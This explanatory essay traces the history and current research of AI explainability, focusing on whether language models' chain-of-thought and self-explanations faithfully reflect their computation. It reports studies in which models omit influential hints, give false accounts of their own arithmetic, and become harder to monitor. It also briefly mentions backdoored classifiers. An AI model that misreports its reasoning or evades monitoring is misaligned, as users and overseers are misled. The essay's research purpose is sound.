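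Helping developers is also a legitimate goal in itself, and it can benefit users. One DARPA team used explanation techniques to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence, which raised its accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%. Another built a tool that helped people find classifiers that someone had secretly trained to fail when a particular pattern appeared. A person using it did better than the automated detectors available in 2020. Neither result required an explanation that would make sense to a doctor or loan officer.

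Researchers who build explanations for developers still need to test them on developers. In Kaur and colleagues' study, data scientists noticed fewer than half of the planted problems, even with explanation tools designed for their profession. Bhatt and colleagues found that many organisations considered it important for explanations to agree with experts' intuition. By that standard, an accurate explanation of a faulty model would look bad, even though it is the one a developer most needs.

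## Language models that explain in words

In 2019 Mueller and colleagues ended their history of explanation systems by predicting that researchers building third-generation systems would relearn many of the lessons that their predecessors had drawn from the first generation and applied in the second. One lesson was that users need a general picture of how a system works as well as reasons for single decisions. Another was that an explanation should suit the user's knowledge and goals, and should cover why the system rejected the alternatives. Earlier researchers had also learned that justifying an answer is different from describing how the system reached it, and that explanations have to be tested on people.

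First-generation explanations had read badly wherever a rule didn't match the way people think. Mueller and colleagues also expected a language problem in newer systems, whose sentences would be hard to connect to their real decision processes. They had in mind early chatbots and programs that answered questions about pictures. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to explain almost anything, including the chatbot's own answers, so there is much better material for testing the forecast.

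### Words before and after the answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. To write a reply, the program runs the network on the conversation so far, adds a predicted word, and repeats the process with the longer text. The chatbot has no separate explanation routine like MYCIN's, so it produces explanations in the same way as the rest of its replies.

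A language model may write its explanation before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to think step by step and find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical reply works out that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and that the perimeter is therefore 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Researchers call this a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write one before they answer. Each written step becomes part of the text that the network processes next, so the steps can affect the answer, just as writing down 13 here makes it easier to reach 30.

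The explanation may also come afterwards, if the user asks how the model got its answer. The answer is already part of the conversation by then, so the explanation can't have influenced it. Either way, the text doesn't record the calculations inside the network that produced each word.

MYCIN's rule traces recorded the rules the program had applied, but they contained phrases like "air conformation" and gave no reasons for the rules. A language model can give a reason for every step in fluent English, for a child or for a cardiologist, but the user can't tell from the text whether those reasons had anything to do with the answer.

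Barez and colleagues ask that an explanation's steps be relevant to the answer, that the answer depend on them, that they include every critical cause, and that they be sound reasoning. The explanation doesn't have to list every calculation. In the triangle example, an explanation would fail if the prompt contained the incorrect sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 and the model copied 32 into its last step without mentioning the source. It would also fail if the model calculated the third side as 16 but used 13 a few lines later, because a reader who followed the steps would get a different answer.

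Sound reasoning is a doubtful requirement, because a program can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, as the Digitalis Advisor did with myxedema. Barez and colleagues concede this but still count soundness among the necessary conditions.

### Hints left out of the explanation

Researchers usually test written reasoning by introducing a known influence on a model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In an early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023, described by Barez and colleagues) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models often chose that position on the next question too, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

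*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a more direct version of the test. The researcher runs the model on a question and records its answer, say A. The researcher then picks another option at random, say C, and runs the model again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model still answers A, the case doesn't count. If it switches to C, the written reasoning passes only if it mentions the hint.

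In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran tests of this kind on reasoning models. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Such omissions could easily mislead a user. Suppose a doctor describes a patient and adds that she suspects pneumonia. The model agrees and lists clinical reasons. If the model agreed because of her remark but its explanation leaves that out, she will mistake her own suspicion for an independent second opinion.

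Zaman and Srivastava think the test is too harsh, because an explanation can leave out one cause and still describe others correctly. They repeated it on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so some of the reasoning had affected the answers even though it omitted the hint.

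They also generated many explanations for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention the professor was close to 90%. For the other two it stayed below 50%, and generating more explanations made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata. They conclude that many explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

This is a reasonable defence of written reasoning as a research tool, but it should give users little reassurance. If every attempt were equally likely to mention the hint, a 13% chance per attempt would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. A researcher can compare 16 explanations, but a user normally reads one, and it may omit the cause that would have changed their mind. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate the problem, but consider any notable amount of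 unfaithfulness dangerous.

Other experiments have used more extreme hints, some expressing hatred of humans. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models can act on such reasoning while giving explanations that look acceptable.

Models also need their written steps less than they used to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news article on the institute's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. On a broader set of 43 benchmarks, *Think Fast* (2026) found that the length of task models could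 complete with a 50% success rate without written reasoning had doubled about every 373 days, to just over three minutes. If a model could have reached its answer without the steps, there is less reason to assume that the steps explain it.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can also ignore a model's written explanation and trace how the network produced its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, using diagrams called attribution graphs.

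A single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for those units, made up of 30 million "features". Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. For each prompt, the researchers calculated which features were active and how strongly each affected the others and the answer. They removed the features that had little effect, then grouped the rest by meaning and labelled the groups by hand.

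The graph therefore comes from a proxy model, and like LIME's explanations it may misdescribe the original. The researchers added nodes to the graph for whatever the proxy failed to reproduce. They also tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. For example, when the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing the features for Texas and activating those for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

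For 36 + 59, the graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One was approximate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method, which is the one taught in schools. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums.

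The reply is a false account of how the model reached its answer, but it is a good justification. Anyone who knows the school method can follow it and confirm that 95 is right, which is what Fok and Weld want from an explanation. The two parallel calculations would be much less useful for that. But a developer trying to predict the model's mistakes needs those calculations, because the reply would lead them to look for errors in carrying when the model may be making errors in its estimate. Clancey had noticed something similar in the physicians who helped build MYCIN, whose reasons for a rule were often not the steps they had taken.

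Few users could work with the graphs directly. Lindsey and colleagues describe their interface as fairly complex and slow to master. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph captured only a small part of what the model had done. Anthropic says it takes a person a few hours to understand the result, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

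A simplified graph is easier to read. In one example, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and the model suggested asking about her vision. The simplified graph showed that her symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named, and that those features had led to the question. A doctor could understand this at a glance, but only because researchers had already grouped and labelled the features. The researchers also picked a textbook case, and warn that such tools are not advanced enough for anyone to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

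### Longer explanations and more confidence

Most users can judge a model's answer only from the model's words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people could judge an answer from its explanation. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

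The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which chatbots don't normally display. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and type of question | Model's own probabilities | People reading its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
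| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' calculations therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, and the explanations conveyed little of it.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the opening phrase, which was "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one had 34, and the briefest version, which gave only the answer and the level of certainty, had about 9. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average score at this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the opening phrases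 regardless of how confident the model was, but they did this equally for every length.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the ratings people had given when the wording happened to match the model's confidence. These ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better than ratings of the usual explanations did. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they rejected a model's answer, they chose the right one 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can look it up or ask someone else.

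This is good evidence that length alone can make an explanation more persuasive, because the researchers showed the same questions with explanations of different lengths. The models are now old, though, and newer ones may write differently. Participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the study doesn't show whether a conversation would have exposed the wrong answers. The studies that turned SHAP charts into plain language or chatbot replies mostly measured whether people liked the result. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered decisions, but it can't separate better judgement from a greater willingness to accept the AI's answers.

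### Teaching people about the model

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should work out what a user knows and misunderstands, and use this to teach the user how the model itself works. The model would offer clarifications without being asked, and improve its understanding of what the user knows during the conversation.

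Chatbots already adapt a little to what a user knows. If a user mentions that they know nothing about gravitational waves, the remark stays in the conversation and can affect later explanations. Kim and colleagues count this as an implicit user model. An explicit model might be an organised record of what the user has understood and what confuses them, much like the student models of the 1980s.

Kim and colleagues' main examples are hypothetical. In one, a model with access to a software project's whole history of experiments and discussions points out patterns that its developers have missed. In another, a chess program teaches a player a strategy that no human has discovered, setting puzzles just beyond the player's ability. This example builds on an experiment by Schut and colleagues (2025), who taught chess grandmasters concepts drawn from the program AlphaZero. Its results support the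 idea that people can learn from a machine's concepts, but Kim and colleagues present the conversational tutor as a future extension and report no experiment of their own with users.

They do suggest how to run one. After the conversation, researchers could show the user new cases and ask what the model would do, or see whether a chess player's rating improves. They admit that such tests would be expensive and hard to repeat, because each user's replies change the explanation that follows. For early development, they suggest having language models play the user. This would be cheap, but a simulated user may not be confused by the same things as a real one, and an explanation might satisfy one language model only because another wrote it.

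A more basic difficulty, which Kim and colleagues accept, is that models have little insight into why they behave as they do. They propose that the user and the model find out together by trying new cases and comparing the results. That could work for observable behaviour, such as a preference for flowery language, but it would not reveal how Claude adds numbers.

Follow-up questions have the same limit. Moore and Swartout's reactive explainer could consult a stored plan when a user typed "Huh?". A language model can rephrase far more flexibly, but if its first explanation was made up, a clarification may only add more made-up detail. Kim and colleagues recommend other methods, including tracing the network's internal mechanisms, when safety is at stake or the model might be deceptive.

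### How the 2019 forecast has held up

Mueller and colleagues wrote only that they "might predict" that old lessons would be relearned, and gave no date, so their forecast is hard to refute. They were half right about language. The nonsensical wording they thought new systems might share with the first generation has largely gone, but matching words to the decision process is still difficult, and good writing now hides the problem. A physician could see that MYCIN's trace was awkward, but nothing looks wrong in Claude's account of how it adds numbers.

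Researchers have had to relearn that justifying an answer is different from reporting how it was computed. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and judged that 217 treated the written reasoning as an account of what the model had computed. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. The exact share is uncertain because a language model classified the papers from excerpts. Davis and colleagues made a similar assumption in 1975, when they took a display of MYCIN's rules to be a reasonable explanation, but they had better grounds because MYCIN had actually applied those rules.

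User models fit the forecast most closely. Kim and colleagues draw on psychology, education and research on human-computer interaction, but they don't cite Kass and Finin, Moore and Swartout, or Clancey. They seem to have arrived at the second generation's central idea through other sources, and they haven't yet tested whether it works better this time.

Users can now ask in their own words why a model rejected another answer. MYCIN answered such questions by checking its rules, but a language model responds with more text, which may be no more reliable than its first explanation. Changing the question and running the model again, as researchers do in the hint experiments, gives better evidence. The doctor who suspects pneumonia could describe the same patient in a new conversation, leave out her suspicion, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

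Researchers have made less progress towards giving users a general picture of the system. A chain of thought covers one answer and an attribution graph covers one prompt, so users can't learn from either which kinds of question the model is likely to get wrong.
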